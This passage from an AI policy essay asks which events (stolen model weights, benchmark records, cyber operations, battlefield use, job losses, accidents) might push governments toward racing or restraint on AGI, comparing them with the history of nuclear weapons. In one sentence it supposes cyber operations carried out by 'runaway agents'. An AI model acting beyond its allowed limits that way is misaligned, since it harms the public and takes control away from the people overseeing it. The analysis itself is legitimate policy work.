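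Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has argued against relying on wake-up calls, and there are good reasons for caution. A suitable event may never happen, or may come when a more dangerous system already exists. People may also blame something other than AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that an AI model had helped design a virus would be harder still. If incidents grow worse gradually, each one may seem only slightly worse than the last.

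An alarming event can also make AI seem more necessary. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, companies would offer better AI as the defence, and they might be right. After a pandemic, governments would want AI to help develop vaccines. Politicians who already favour an AI race could treat a foreign attack as proof that their country was behind. Advocates of restraint therefore benefit from such an event only if they have a workable plan and can show that AI development itself was the cause.

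### How AI differs from a bomb test

AGI may never produce an event like Hiroshima, which alerted every government to the atomic bomb at almost the same time. Uranium can explode only above a critical mass, but AI models have improved in many steps, and experts disagree about which step would count as AGI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants at a meeting on AGI, including two members of Congress, broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems gain abilities and do not depend on a single milestone. A leader who only compares each model with the previous one may never find a reason to act, even though the total change over three years is enormous.

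News of AI progress comes mainly from companies that want customers, investors or government help. The American government could confirm the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 without Moscow's help, but a government checking an AI company's claim needs access to the model, which foreign governments usually lack. Even a government with access may get misleading results. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

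Finally, a leader can withhold its best system. An atmospheric nuclear test leaves debris that outsiders can detect, but a model can run in a data centre without outsiders learning what it can do. Anthropic announced that Mythos existed, but a developer could keep even a system's existence secret. Secrecy could delay a rival's response, which would be an advantage according to Branwen's argument. It could also cause a false alarm like the missile gap if governments wrongly suspected that a hidden AGI existed.

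### Events that might move a government

The response of a government that discounts AGI would depend on the event. The table rates eight events by whether officials could trust the evidence, whether it would show that AGI is feasible, how public the event would be and how directly it would affect national power. "Racing" means faster development, and "restraint" means limits on development or use. The ratings are judgements based on the historical cases.

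| Event | Credibility | Evidence that AGI is feasible | Publicity | Link to national power | Likeliest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stolen internal report** | Low until tested | Weak | None | Strong, if true | Limited racing |
| **Stolen model weights** | Very high | Strong, for an advanced model | None at first | Strong | Racing by the thief |
| **Benchmark record** | Moderate | Weak | Mostly among specialists | Weak | Neither |
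| **Verified scientific result** | Very high | Partial | High | Usually weak | Neither |
| **Large cyber operation** | High for the damage, lower for the cause | Partial | High if services fail | Strong | Racing or restraint, depending on the attacker |
| **Battlefield use** | High for the armies involved | Weak | Variable | Very strong | Racing in military AI |
| **Rapid job loss** | Moderate | Partial | Very high | Indirect | Restraint on use |
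| **Accident** | High for the harm, lower for the cause | Weak | Very high | Weak | Restraint, if AI is clearly to blame |

Suppose that Chinese agents steal an internal report in which researchers at an American laboratory write that AI now does most of their research. Officials might suspect a plant, or think that the researchers were trying to impress their managers. Beria was in a similar position in 1941. But AI researchers can often test a stolen method cheaply on a small model, whereas Soviet physicists had no separated uranium to check the British figures with. The report would probably lead first to an exploratory programme, and then to a larger one if the method worked.

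Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. Stealing them would be like receiving the cavity magnetron, but without an ally's help. The thief's scientists could measure the system's abilities, and if those were close to AGI, their leaders would have secret proof that AGI is feasible. That makes stolen weights the strongest candidate for triggering a secret Chinese crash programme. However, a government that can copy its rival's model has less need to build its own, although it could not learn from the weights alone how to train the next one. The victim would probably tighten security and might also race harder because its lead had shrunk.

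Test scores are far less likely to prompt action. Even when an outside organisation keeps the questions secret, a high score shows only success on that test, and officials have seen many records broken. A mathematical proof can be almost beyond dispute, as the Riemann proof was, but a defence minister may still learn little from it about power. A practical way to break common encryption would be an exception. The discoverer could prove it in minutes by decoding a message chosen by someone else, and every government would know that its own secrets were at risk. This would start a race whether or not anyone called the system AGI.

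The response to a cyber operation would depend on who carried it out. If investigators blamed a rival state, the victim country would want the same capability, as Beijing seems to have wanted after Mythos. If they blamed criminals or runaway agents, it would have more reason to restrict access to AI models or demand safety tests. A government might have to restrict a model it had paid for. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises for senior German, Dutch and French officials in which criminals exploit a fictional model that a government had backed. Visible disruption would probably affect the response more than technical novelty. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the line down and drivers queued for petrol.

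War shows the link between AI and power most directly, and any general would find it hard to ignore a clear defeat by an AI-equipped army. But such a defeat would mainly encourage spending on drones, targeting software and the chips to run them. Ukraine has already captured a position using only unmanned machines, and armies have treated such successes as a reason to buy robots. A government could spend heavily on military AI for years and still regard AGI as distant.

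Job losses would put more pressure on elected leaders than any of the technical events, because voters would feel them directly. But the losses would take months to appear in the statistics, and economists would argue about the cause. Governments would most likely respond with relief payments and limits on replacing workers, neither of which would necessarily slow research. Planners in China, who want machines to make up for a shrinking workforce, might see the same evidence as a sign of success.

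Accidents offer the best chance of restraint, if people agree on the cause. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and starts a pandemic. In a real outbreak, the government would be treating the sick and buying vaccines long before it knew where the virus had come from. The country responsible might then tighten its rules, while its rival carried on, believing that only its own laboratories were safe. An accident that clearly involved AI and harmed both countries would give each a reason to stop, and some grounds for thinking the other had one too.
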